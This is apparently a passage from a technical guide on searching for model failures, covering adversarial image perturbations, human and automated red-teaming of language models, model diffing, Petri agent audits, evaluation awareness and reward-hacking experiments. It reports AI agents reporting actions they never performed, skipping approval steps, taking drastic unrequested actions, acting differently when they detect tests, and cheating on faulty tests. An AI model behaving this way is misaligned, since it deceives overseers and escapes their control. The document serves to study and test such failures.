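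Matton and colleagues used different models as editor and judge, and tested models from other families (Gemma, Mistral and Qwen). But Opus and Sonnet both come from Anthropic, so they may still share some blind spots. The experiments also included an older method, out-of-context prompting, in which the model under test writes its own edits. Without extra training, it scored 0.777 on the biographies, compared with 0.792 for a simple average over Claude's edits. The methods differ in other ways too, so this small gap is weak evidence of how risky self-editing is. A human audit is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on any of the models.

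### Expert-written or generated variants

The argument for using experts is that they know the task. Wu and colleagues found that random Polyjuice variants of inference examples and duplicate questions were sometimes no more useful for training than the same number of ordinary examples. They suspect that Polyjuice lacked the knowledge to choose changes that mattered, and they had to mark the words for it to replace. Polyjuice also used negative words slightly more often than positive ones in some contexts, so a large set of its variants can be biased.

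The main arguments for generating variants are lower cost and greater variety. On contrast sets that Polyjuice generated and crowd workers labelled, models scored 8.9 to 19.3 points lower than on the original examples. In Gardner and colleagues' expert-written sets, the average drop for classification tasks was 9.8 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that Polyjuice can produce contrast sets without experts. However, a similar drop is weak evidence of similar quality, because wrong labels also lower a model's score. Gardner and colleagues checked for wrong labels by taking some of their own tests.

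A second experiment gives better evidence about variety. Thirteen graduate students studied a model that detects duplicate questions, using a chart meant to show which words mattered most. They wrote variants, mostly by changing the words that the chart ranked highest, and then predicted the model's answers to new ones. They were wrong on 45% of the Polyjuice variants that a program had picked as surprising, which is close to guessing. Two other students took 1.5 to 2 hours to write surprising variants by hand for 20 questions. An independent rater found 85% of these fluent, compared with 95% of the generated ones.

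Having many variants also helps analysts avoid reading too much into one. A model wrongly labelled "This woman isn't looking out the window" a contradiction of its premise but correctly labelled the "is not" version neutral, so it seemed oddly sensitive to the contraction. When Wu and colleagues generated negations for 895 other examples, each form changed the answer from neutral to contradiction about 43% of the time. Replacing the first word with "no", as in "No woman is looking", did so 92.8% of the time. Some of those changes were correct, but the pattern gave the developers something much more useful to investigate than the contraction.

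Experts are therefore most useful for choosing the edits and deciding the right answers. The lender's loan officer could write thirty pairs of applications about irregular pay and note why the right decision differs within each pair. A language model could then make the same edits to several thousand applications, and the officer would read a few hundred of the results.

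## Searching for inputs on which the model fails

The loan officer's thirty pairs test a failure that the lender already suspects. To find one that nobody suspects, a tester has to search. Let A be the set of allowed inputs, and let s(x) be a failure score, which is higher the worse the model does on input x. The search problem is then:

among all x in A, find those with the highest s(x)

If the credit model estimates the risk of default, s(x) could be that estimate for applicants whom a loan officer would approve. A pass-or-fail result would also work, but with a continuous score the tester can see when an edit has brought the model closer to failing, even if its decision hasn't changed.

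Random testing is the baseline for judging a search method. A failure that affects one input in 10,000 takes 10,000 random tests to find on average, so a search is worthwhile if it finds the failure sooner. Testers also want failures that differ from one another, and a search that maximises only a failure score can return many near-copies of the same input.

### Which inputs to allow

The choice of A largely decides whether the results matter in use. The lender has at least three options:

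| Allowed inputs | What the search can return | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past applications | Real applicants | Anyone unlike past applicants |
| Any value in any column | Many people who could not exist | Very little |
| Rows that pass the loan officer's rules | People who could apply | Real applicants whom the rules wrongly exclude |

For images, nobody can write down rules for what is plausible. Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, define the failures they want as the legitimate images on which the classifier's label f(x) differs from the correct label o(x). To approximate the set of legitimate images, they trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. Their search has four steps:

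1. Encode a training image, change the numbers slightly, and decode the result into a new image.
2. Keep the new image if the classifier's answer differs from the original image's label.
3. Group similar failures and generate more images from each group.
4. Show each group to a person, who either rejects it or gives the whole group one label.

A traffic-sign classifier got 98.7% of ordinary test images right, but only 27.8% of the images from the eight groups that this search found. Among other errors, it read certain 50 km/h signs as 80 km/h. A low score is expected because the groups were chosen for their failures, but it shows that the search found whole kinds of sign that the classifier misreads, not just isolated images.

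However, the decoder learned what signs look like from the training images, so the search will probably miss any kind of sign that those images don't include. This makes the method better at exploring the edges of the training data than at finding systematic gaps in it.

### Small computed changes to an image

Much of the early work on automated search used a far narrower set of allowed inputs: copies of a picture with changes too small for people to notice. Interest in these grew after a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. A common method, projected gradient descent, works like this:

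1. Calculate, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would push the classifier toward a wrong answer.
2. Change all the pixels slightly in those directions.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved beyond a set limit, such as 8 of the 255 brightness levels.
4. Repeat, perhaps 100 times.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial errors have the same source as the more familiar errors that classifiers make on grainy pictures. A developer who isn't worried about attackers might otherwise reasonably ignore adversarial changes to an image, because no ordinary camera would produce exactly those changes.

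Suppose a tester adds random noise of typical size σ to every number in a picture, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original picture to the nearest failure is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A small colour image of 3,072 numbers moves much further than that under noise, by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. The nearest failure is therefore more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

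Noise rarely moves a picture across the boundary because it spreads over 3,072 directions, and only one of them leads straight there. A computed change follows that direction, but noise typically moves the picture along it by just 0.1, so it crosses a boundary 0.23 away in only 1% of cases.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several image classifiers. For most test images, the nearest failure they could find was roughly as far away as the formula predicts. They also cite a theorem showing that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies have a failure no further away than the formula's distance. To double that distance from 0.23 to 0.46, developers would have to cut the error rate under the same noise from 1% to about 1 in 600,000.

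When a tiny computed change to an input makes a model fail, the changed input is often just the nearest point in a region of failures that ordinary disturbances also reach. Such a failure usually doesn't need its own explanation. Measuring errors under ordinary disturbances is much easier than finding the nearest failure, and the result is closer to what users will experience.

Testers need several kinds of disturbance, though. Training a classifier on computed changes made it better at handling noise and blur, but its accuracy on pictures with severely reduced contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for a classifier with ordinary training. Some disturbances are also easy to introduce by accident. One classifier got 57% of very noisy pictures right when the researchers added the noise in memory. The published version of the same test stores the pictures as compressed JPEG files, which look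 almost the same to people, and the classifier got only 10% of those right.

A search may find no failures because the search itself is poor. Ford and colleagues re-examined several published defences against computed changes and found that these had made the calculation in step 1 useless, so the search missed failures that were still there. Testing with noise would have revealed the problem quickly, because none of the defences reduced errors under noise.

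### People writing inputs against a live model

Small changes to pixels have no close equivalent in text, where changing one word can change the meaning. Instead, people can write the difficult inputs. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues paid crowd workers to do this for the SNLI task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open.

1. The writer receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence for which that label is correct.
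2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
4. If the model was wrong, the writer suggests a reason, and two other people check the label. A third person breaks ties.
5. The researchers train a new model on the collected examples and begin another round against it.

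One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer added the statement that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This statement follows from the passage, but the model classified it as undetermined. The writer suspected that the word "believed" caused the error. A tester could check this by changing "believed they knew" to "knew".

| Round | Model under attack | Attempts the model apparently got wrong | Errors that other people confirmed | Average tries per passage |
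| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

In the second and third rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors. Without the checkers, much of the dataset would have been the writers' own mistakes.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into an open platform that runs in a web browser. Writers look for examples that a model will misclassify and another person will not. The platform began with four language tasks, and *Dynatask* (2022) extended it so that other researchers could set up their own tasks.

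After collecting examples that fool a model, someone still has to sort them to learn what the model is bad at. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), one expert spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 examples with the kinds of reasoning they required. The share that required reasoning about numbers fell from 40.8% in the first round to 38.5% in the second and 20.3% in the third. Williams and colleagues expected a pattern like this, because a model trained on the examples that fooled its predecessor should get better at them, and writers then have to find other weaknesses.

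The timing only partly fits this explanation. The second round's model had already trained on the first round's examples, yet the share barely fell. The large drop came in the third round, when the researchers also added news, fiction and other texts to the Wikipedia passages. The added texts may simply contain fewer dates and figures.

### Whether such inputs are fair to the model

If the inputs reflect the weaknesses of the model under attack, they make a poor basis for comparing it with others. The results of Nie and colleagues show how badly a comparison can go wrong. The table gives the accuracy of two models with the same training data, where guessing would score 33%:

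| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (written against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT necessarily scores zero on the first round, because that round's test set contains only examples that the same model got wrong. BERT beats RoBERTa on the other two rounds, even though RoBERTa does better on SNLI, because the ranking depends on which model the writers were trying to fool.

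Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models, one at a time, to filter easy examples out of test sets. Filtering with stronger models left harder tests, which lowered the scores of the models being evaluated. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and a similar question-answering dataset, attacking a stronger model also lowered scores broadly, but it lowered the attacked model's score disproportionately. Gardner and colleagues, who were also worried about this bias, wrote their contrast sets without looking at any model's answers.

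The purpose of error analysis, though, is to find one model's faults, and a fault that no other model shares will still cause the lender to refuse good applicants. The objection matters when the lender uses the inputs it found to choose between its model and a vendor's. It could then run an equally long search against each model, or have the loan officer write the tests without seeing either model's decisions.

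The same caution applies to two versions of one model. In the second round, Nie and colleagues had the writers attack a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa each time, from a set of copies that differed only in their random starting points. The attacked models got 19.3% of the resulting test set right, since an example had to fool only one copy to be included. A retrained model may therefore avoid some of its predecessor's failures by chance.

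### A language model proposes tests and a person chooses

Writing inputs by hand is slow, and a round on Dynabench can take months. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, in which a language model (GPT-3 in the paper's experiments) writes most of the tests. A person decides which tests are valid and where to look next.

1. The person starts a topic with a few tests, each with an input and an expected result, such as "I am a racial minority" and "not negative".
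2. The language model sees about seven tests from the topic, usually with the ones closest to failure at the end, where they influence it most. It proposes 25 to 150 more.
3. The program runs all the proposals through the model under test and sorts them by failure score, which here is the probability of "negative".
4. The person reads the top few, accepts the valid ones, and sorts them into narrower topics.
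5. The accepted tests become examples for the next set of proposals.

The tests get harder because each round builds on the near-failures from the last. One user began with "This is not good", and a commercial sentiment model gave "positive" a probability of 0. The probability rose to 0.28 for a later suggestion about pizza, 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

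The person is there to catch proposals with the wrong expected answer. For example, the language model suggested that "I am tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a later version, AdaTest++, which adds a "Not sure" option for cases a tester can't settle. AdaTest++ also shows the topics as a tree of folders so testers can see what they have covered.

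Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, the grid of capabilities and templates. Ten people with machine learning experience used both tools to test a sentiment model and a text-completion model, with eight minutes for each task. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, not counting invalid tests and near-duplicates. Some of these failures were on topics where the same sentiment model had error rates of 4% and 0% on the earlier CheckList tests. The templates had missed small variations in wording that changed the model's output. For example, the model labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral.

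In a second study, 24 people without technical backgrounds looked for political statements that an automated moderation tool wrongly labelled toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a faster version of Dynabench's interface. Everyone used AdaTest second, so practice probably helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as productive.

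Half of the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote test statements for both sides. Six other people then judged whether they might appropriately post the statements themselves. They accepted statements from writers who shared their politics twice as often as statements from writers imitating those politics. The lender should likewise ask people who have done seasonal work to help test how its model treats seasonal workers, since the loan officer's idea of a typical case may be wrong.

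Many of the failures occurred in more than one model. When Ribeiro and Lundberg ran tests developed against Microsoft's sentiment model on Google's, the tests for most topics exposed failures immediately. The immigration tests did not, but one more round of suggestions found failures there too. Tests from one search are therefore a good place to start the next, though not a fair way to rank the two models.

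### Letting each result guide the next test

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, take the person out of the loop. One language model, the Challenger, writes the tests. The model under test, called the Target, responds, and a judge model decides whether it failed. The tests cover 12 categories of risk, including made-up facts, excessive refusals and compliance with harmful requests. Each round has seven steps:

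1. Read the results so far.
2. Choose a category and a testing strategy.
3. Where possible, retrieve a related case (a "seed") from existing benchmarks.
4. Have the Challenger write a new test that differs from recent ones in features such as language, format or setting.
5. Run the test on the Target.
6. Have the judge decide whether the Target failed, and how seriously.
7. Save the full record for use in later rounds.

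The program begins by trying every category once. After that, it has to divide its tests between categories that have already produced failures and categories that it has barely explored. It usually does this with Thompson sampling. If category r has produced f failures in n tests, the program draws a random number from

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and picks the category with the highest draw. This is the same distribution that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for estimating an error rate. For a category with 4 failures in 10 tests, the draws centre on about 0.42, while for one with no failures in 10 tests they centre on about 0.08. After a single test without a failure, they centre on 0.33 and vary widely, so a category that the program has hardly tested still has a good chance of selection.

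In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found no failures. The thirteenth exposed a failure in which the model built on an earlier falsehood. The search then shifted toward the two weakest categories, which received 58 of the 87 tests that followed the first 12.

To measure the benefit, Zhang and colleagues compared this loop with sending the Target the original seeds unchanged. They used Kimi K2.6 as the Target and tried seven models as Challenger and as judge, in all 49 combinations:

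| Source of the tests | Average failure rate | Range across the seven judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original seeds, unchanged | 2.9% | 0–5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as Challenger | 12.7% | 8.1–22.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3–21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7–27.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0–28.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7–34.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3–38.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7–77.0% |

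Every combination of Challenger and judge found failures at a higher rate than the unchanged seeds. The measured rate for the same Target, Kimi, ranges from 8.1% to 77.0%, so it reflects the search more than it reflects Kimi. The choice of Challenger accounts for 73.9% of the variation, and the choice of judge for only 5.6% on its own. But when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, changing the judge moved the rate by almost 50 percentage points, partly because the program uses the judge's verdicts to choose what to test next.

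The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning. Unlike the unchanged seeds, the loop uses a strong model to write new tests and earlier results to choose what to test. A third condition, in which the Challenger rewrites seeds without seeing any results, would separate these two effects. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a comparison for future work, with equal numbers of tests. Some of the increase in failure rate is also expected, because the program deliberately returns to weak categories. Counting the different failures each method finds would be more useful to a developer.

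Fixed tests are still worth running. On one set of benchmarks about harmful requests, the judge gave Kimi's instruction-following an average risk score of 0.52 out of 5 with the original seeds and only 0.17 with the adaptive search.

Even in an automated search, a person writes the attacking model's instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods for drawing out harmful behaviour and found that their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. They then ran 22,500 simulated trials that varied the instructions but kept the attacking model and its method fixed. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples was associated with more successes, and including explicit definitions of harm with fewer. Two teams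 that use the same search program can therefore get different results from the same model, so readers need to see the instructions to interpret either result.

Searches like CART can also test models that use tools or hold long conversations, which auditor models explore over many turns.

### Comparing two versions of a model

All the searches so far need a failure score, so someone has to define failure in advance and may leave something out. OpenAI's release tests for its GPT-4o update, for example, did not measure sycophancy. When an older version of the model exists, a tester can instead search for inputs on which the two versions behave differently, and decide afterwards which differences are failures.

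Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) presents a method that exaggerates those differences, now also called logit difference amplification. A language model gives every possible next word a score, or logit, and a word with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The method combines the logits from before and after a round of training:

logits_amplified = logits_after + α · (logits_after − logits_before)

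The method samples a word from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats. For any two words, the amplified odds are the new odds multiplied by (new odds / old odds)^α. Suppose training raised the odds of a harmful word over a harmless one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, the amplified odds are 1 in 100. With α = 0.3, they are about 1 in 500, but the effect builds up over the many words of a response.

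Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on small models:

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after training on medical advice of which 5% was bad | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a stage of training | Complying with a request for a hurtful remark | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
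| A model with a hidden trigger | Producing its hidden phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the Llama failure at least once, but only about 90 amplified ones. The OLMo result was an early warning, because by the end of that training stage the ordinary model complied once in every 100 attempts.

However, amplification deliberately raises the failure rate above that of the model users will get, so a tester who finds a failure this way still has to look for it in the ordinary model. If α is too large, the amplified model's text also becomes incoherent. The judge in these experiments seems to have labelled answers harmful too readily, including one that suggested trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

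Other methods look for differences inside the models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026) describes one that can compare models with different architectures. It breaks their internal activity into features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and sorts the features into three lists: those shared by both models, those found only in the first, and those found only in the second. Older tools of this kind tended to match features that weren't the same, which hid the differences.

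Researchers then test a feature by suppressing or amplifying it while the model writes. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The tool found the first feature in all five attempts and the second in four out of five.

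One comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which matter, so people still have to sort through them. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have detected the sycophancy in GPT-4o, but this is untested because the researchers used only small open models.

Simply reading the models' outputs may do about as well as some of these internal methods. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, a program grouped similar ones, and a language model summarised each group as a claim such as "Model A uses more tables". They compared this with a method that finds differences using a sparse autoencoder. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' claims were about equally accurate and applied about equally often.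 (The comparison did not include Anthropic's tool.)

Both methods detected that the newer of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The language model's description was easier to act on, while the sparse autoencoder's referred to vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Both methods failed on a version of the model Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The methods correctly identified that its answers were shorter and worse, but they did not detect the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts could have led to answers that revealed it.

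An agent that writes its own prompts might do better. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a language model access to two other models and up to ten turns to find and check a difference between them. The agent found that Gemini 3 Flash, when asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its heroes more varied names and included women. The agent rarely reported a difference when the two models were secretly the same. It was also better at spotting subtle planted changes, such as a different indentation style in code, than a similar agent that had access only to the altered model.

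But this agent also missed Gemma's assumption about its user. Google DeepMind attributes this to the test model, which training had also changed in more obvious ways. Real updates can have side effects too, though, and a tester would have missed the assumption whatever the reason. In experiments with planted behaviours, the agent was generally better at describing what had changed than at identifying which prompts triggered the behaviour. Testers can investigate the trigger by editing the prompt, as they would for any other suspected cause.

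Comparing versions also reveals only what has changed. If the lender's old and new models both refuse seasonal workers, comparing them will not show it.

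## Finding failures in conversations and agent tasks

The tests so far mostly give a model one input and check one output. Suppose the lender replaces its credit model with an agent, a language model that works in many steps and can use tools. The agent reads an application, fetches the applicant's bank statements, asks questions by email and recommends a decision. It may judge every application well when it has all the facts, yet recommend approving the wrong person because the statement tool returned two months of statements instead of twelve and the agent didn't notice. Editing the application won't reveal this failure, because it depends on what the tool returned.

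Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, also use loan approval as an example. They argue that many failures are visible only in an agent's trajectory, the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and results. If an agent skips the identity check and then approves a creditworthy applicant, its decision is right, so a test of the decision alone would miss the failure.

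Early mistakes can also carry through to later steps. Agents that fix problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and the agent never recovered from a mistake, 33% of 40-step runs would fail.

A tester can't write out such a test in full beforehand, because the applicant's second email depends on what the agent asked after the first. Three plausible replies at each of ten turns give 59,049 possible conversations. Testers therefore use an auditor model, a language model that plays the user and the surroundings and chooses each step during the test.

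### How a Petri audit works

Petri is a free, open-source tool for such audits, which Anthropic released in October 2025. In the lender's case, an audit might go like this:

1. Seed instruction. The tester describes what to test, such as "See whether the agent admits that a bank statement is incomplete when a manager is pressing for a decision."
2. Set-up. The auditor model writes the instructions that the target model (the one under test) will receive, and defines its tools, such as one that fetches statements.
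3. Conversation. The auditor writes the manager's messages. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real bank or applicant is involved.
4. Second attempts. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier turn and try another.
5. Judging. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including how concerning the target's behaviour was.

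Because of step 4, an audit is a search, so its scores depend partly on how persistent the auditor is. A transcript shows that a failure happened, but not why. A system like CHIVE can then edit the conversation to test a suspected cause.

The judge's refusals can also distort the results. When the judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps it without a score, according to the release notes from Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now develops the tool. If judges refuse mostly on the worst transcripts, the average score leaves out the worst failures.

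Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests less obvious. The current third version, which had reached 3.0.9 by May 2026, separates the auditor from the target so that testers can adapt each independently.

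The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the first tests, on 14 models, uncovered deception and whistleblowing. For more recent models, the most detailed account comes from Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*:

- GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing it had come across.
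- Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests placed inside routine work, often after its own reasoning had flagged the problem.
- Claude Opus 4.8 gave in to sympathetic users who pushed back once. In long tasks it also reported actions it had not performed and skipped steps that required approval.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can make an audit's results unreliable because the model may behave differently when it believes its actions have real consequences.

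Suppose the lender's agent hides an incomplete statement in 10% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, but in only 1% when it suspects a test. The failure rate measured in audits will be 8.2% if the agent suspects a test in 20% of them, which is close to the 10% that matters, but only 1.9% if it suspects a test in 90% of them.

It is hard to know which of these cases applies. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models voiced suspicion 17% to 21% of the time, but a model can also suspect a test without saying so. They therefore add a second measure, the realism win rate. They show a copy of the target model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the audit. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

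How often a model says it suspects a test is a lower bound on its evaluation awareness. The win rate, which is how often it identifies the fake when asked to compare two transcripts, is closer to an upper bound, because a model that can do this may not notice the fake in the middle of a task.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways to make audits more realistic. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move, and a copy of the target criticises whatever looks artificial in each. The auditor rewrites them, and a copy of the target chooses between each draft and its revision. After two rounds, a knockout tournament selects one of the four remaining versions. The second, DISH, is for coding tasks and runs the target inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tool descriptions are real.

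The table shows the realism win rates. The first comparison covers 149 scenarios, and the second covers 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each.

| Target model | Ordinary audit | With critique refinement | Ordinary coding audit | With DISH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
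| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding scenarios, the two methods worked better together than either did alone, but most of these rates are still far below 50%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could nearly always identify the audit.

The gains from critique refinement may also be overstated. Copies of the target criticised the drafts, chose between them and made the final comparison, so the auditor may have learned to produce what that particular model rates as realistic. Voiced suspicion is a more independent measure, because two other models scored it. It fell for all four targets, although for GPT-5.5 it started so low that the change is unclear.

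The extra computing could instead pay for a longer search. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, at about the same cost as critique refinement. The worst behaviour it found was worse than anything comparable from the refined audits, but those conversations were less realistic. They recommend the longer search for drawing out as many failures as possible, since current models rarely seem to game their tests. Realism matters more to a tester who wants to know whether good behaviour in the audit would continue in real use. (Testers can also replay real users' conversations, which removes the need to invent a user.)

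### What realism does to the findings

Making an audit more realistic changes which failures appear. With critique refinement, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5.

The fall doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safer than the ordinary audits suggested, because the refined audits never combined the three conditions that triggered its drastic actions. Those conditions were documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter, and no human within reach. The refined audits were gentler and more gradual, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels. If the three conditions occur together in real use, the refined audits would have missed the failure.

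The auditor also drifted from its instructions, because a realistic conversation rarely leads directly to the behaviour the tester wants to see. The drift was largest for GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned the purpose of the test in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at scenarios where the auditor had kept to its instructions, so drift doesn't explain them. Testers should still check that a realistic audit tested the intended behaviour.

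### How the auditor's reading matter changes the score

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) asked in *Audit tools of the trade* whether an auditor does better with more background material. They used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours: following harmful instructions hidden among harmless tasks, supporting a bad code change under pressure, and reward hacking, which means earning a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In this study, reward hacking meant using an unintended workaround on a coding task that could not be done properly.

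GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each served as auditor, with Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. Slater and colleagues ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target, behaviour and material, and averaged the scores of three judge models. The auditor received one of three things:

- No extra material.
- A real codebase to draw on, which earlier work had found to make audits more realistic.
- Transcripts of the target working on a benchmark for a similar behaviour, so that the auditor could learn its habits.

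The codebase lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored close to the minimum with or without it. The transcripts raised the score for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

The transcripts came with the benchmark's abstract, which summarizes its purpose and method. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, most of the increase in scores remained. The benchmark consists of programming problems that no honest solution can pass, so the abstract probably showed the auditor how to build a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. If so, the auditor learned more about tempting models in general than about this model's habits. The transcripts did not raise scores in a differently framed test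 of reward hacking.

It is less clear why the codebase lowered them. It may have limited the auditor to a setting with fewer opportunities to cheat. The judges also rated the audits as more realistic in the two pairs where the score fell, so the targets may have behaved better because the situation was more convincing. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

In both cases, the target model did not change. A developer who gave the auditor a codebase between two releases could see the score fall by more than half and mistakenly credit the new version of the model. Comparing two versions requires the same seed instructions, auditor, background material and judges, and enough audits of each version to average out differences between runs. As with CART, the score depends heavily on the model that writes the tests.

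### Changing one circumstance

An auditor that improvises is good at finding failures but bad at showing what causes them, because two audits from the same seed instruction can differ in dozens of ways. To test a suspected cause, the tester needs a counterfactual variant of the whole scenario. The variant changes one circumstance and keeps the task and everything else the agent can see at the start the same, including files, messages and other agents' work. As with edited prompts, the tester then runs both versions many times and compares the failure rates.

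For the lender, the circumstance might be a line in a shared log showing that another agent approved an application without opening the bank statements. If agents skip the statements more often when they see this line, the line is a cause.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this design in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent might write code that detected the test and returned the expected answer.

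When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, because the cheats came from the teams themselves. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating afterwards. Vaid removed this difficulty by planting records with a chosen number of cheats and comparing agents on the same problems:

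| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat was enough to make most agents cheat. The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% rate at which the model cheated alone. Another experiment suggests that the difference comes from a sentence that agents in teams usually read, which explains that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. A tester who compared lone agents with teams without varying the sentence separately would have attributed its effect to teamwork.

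### Permission or method

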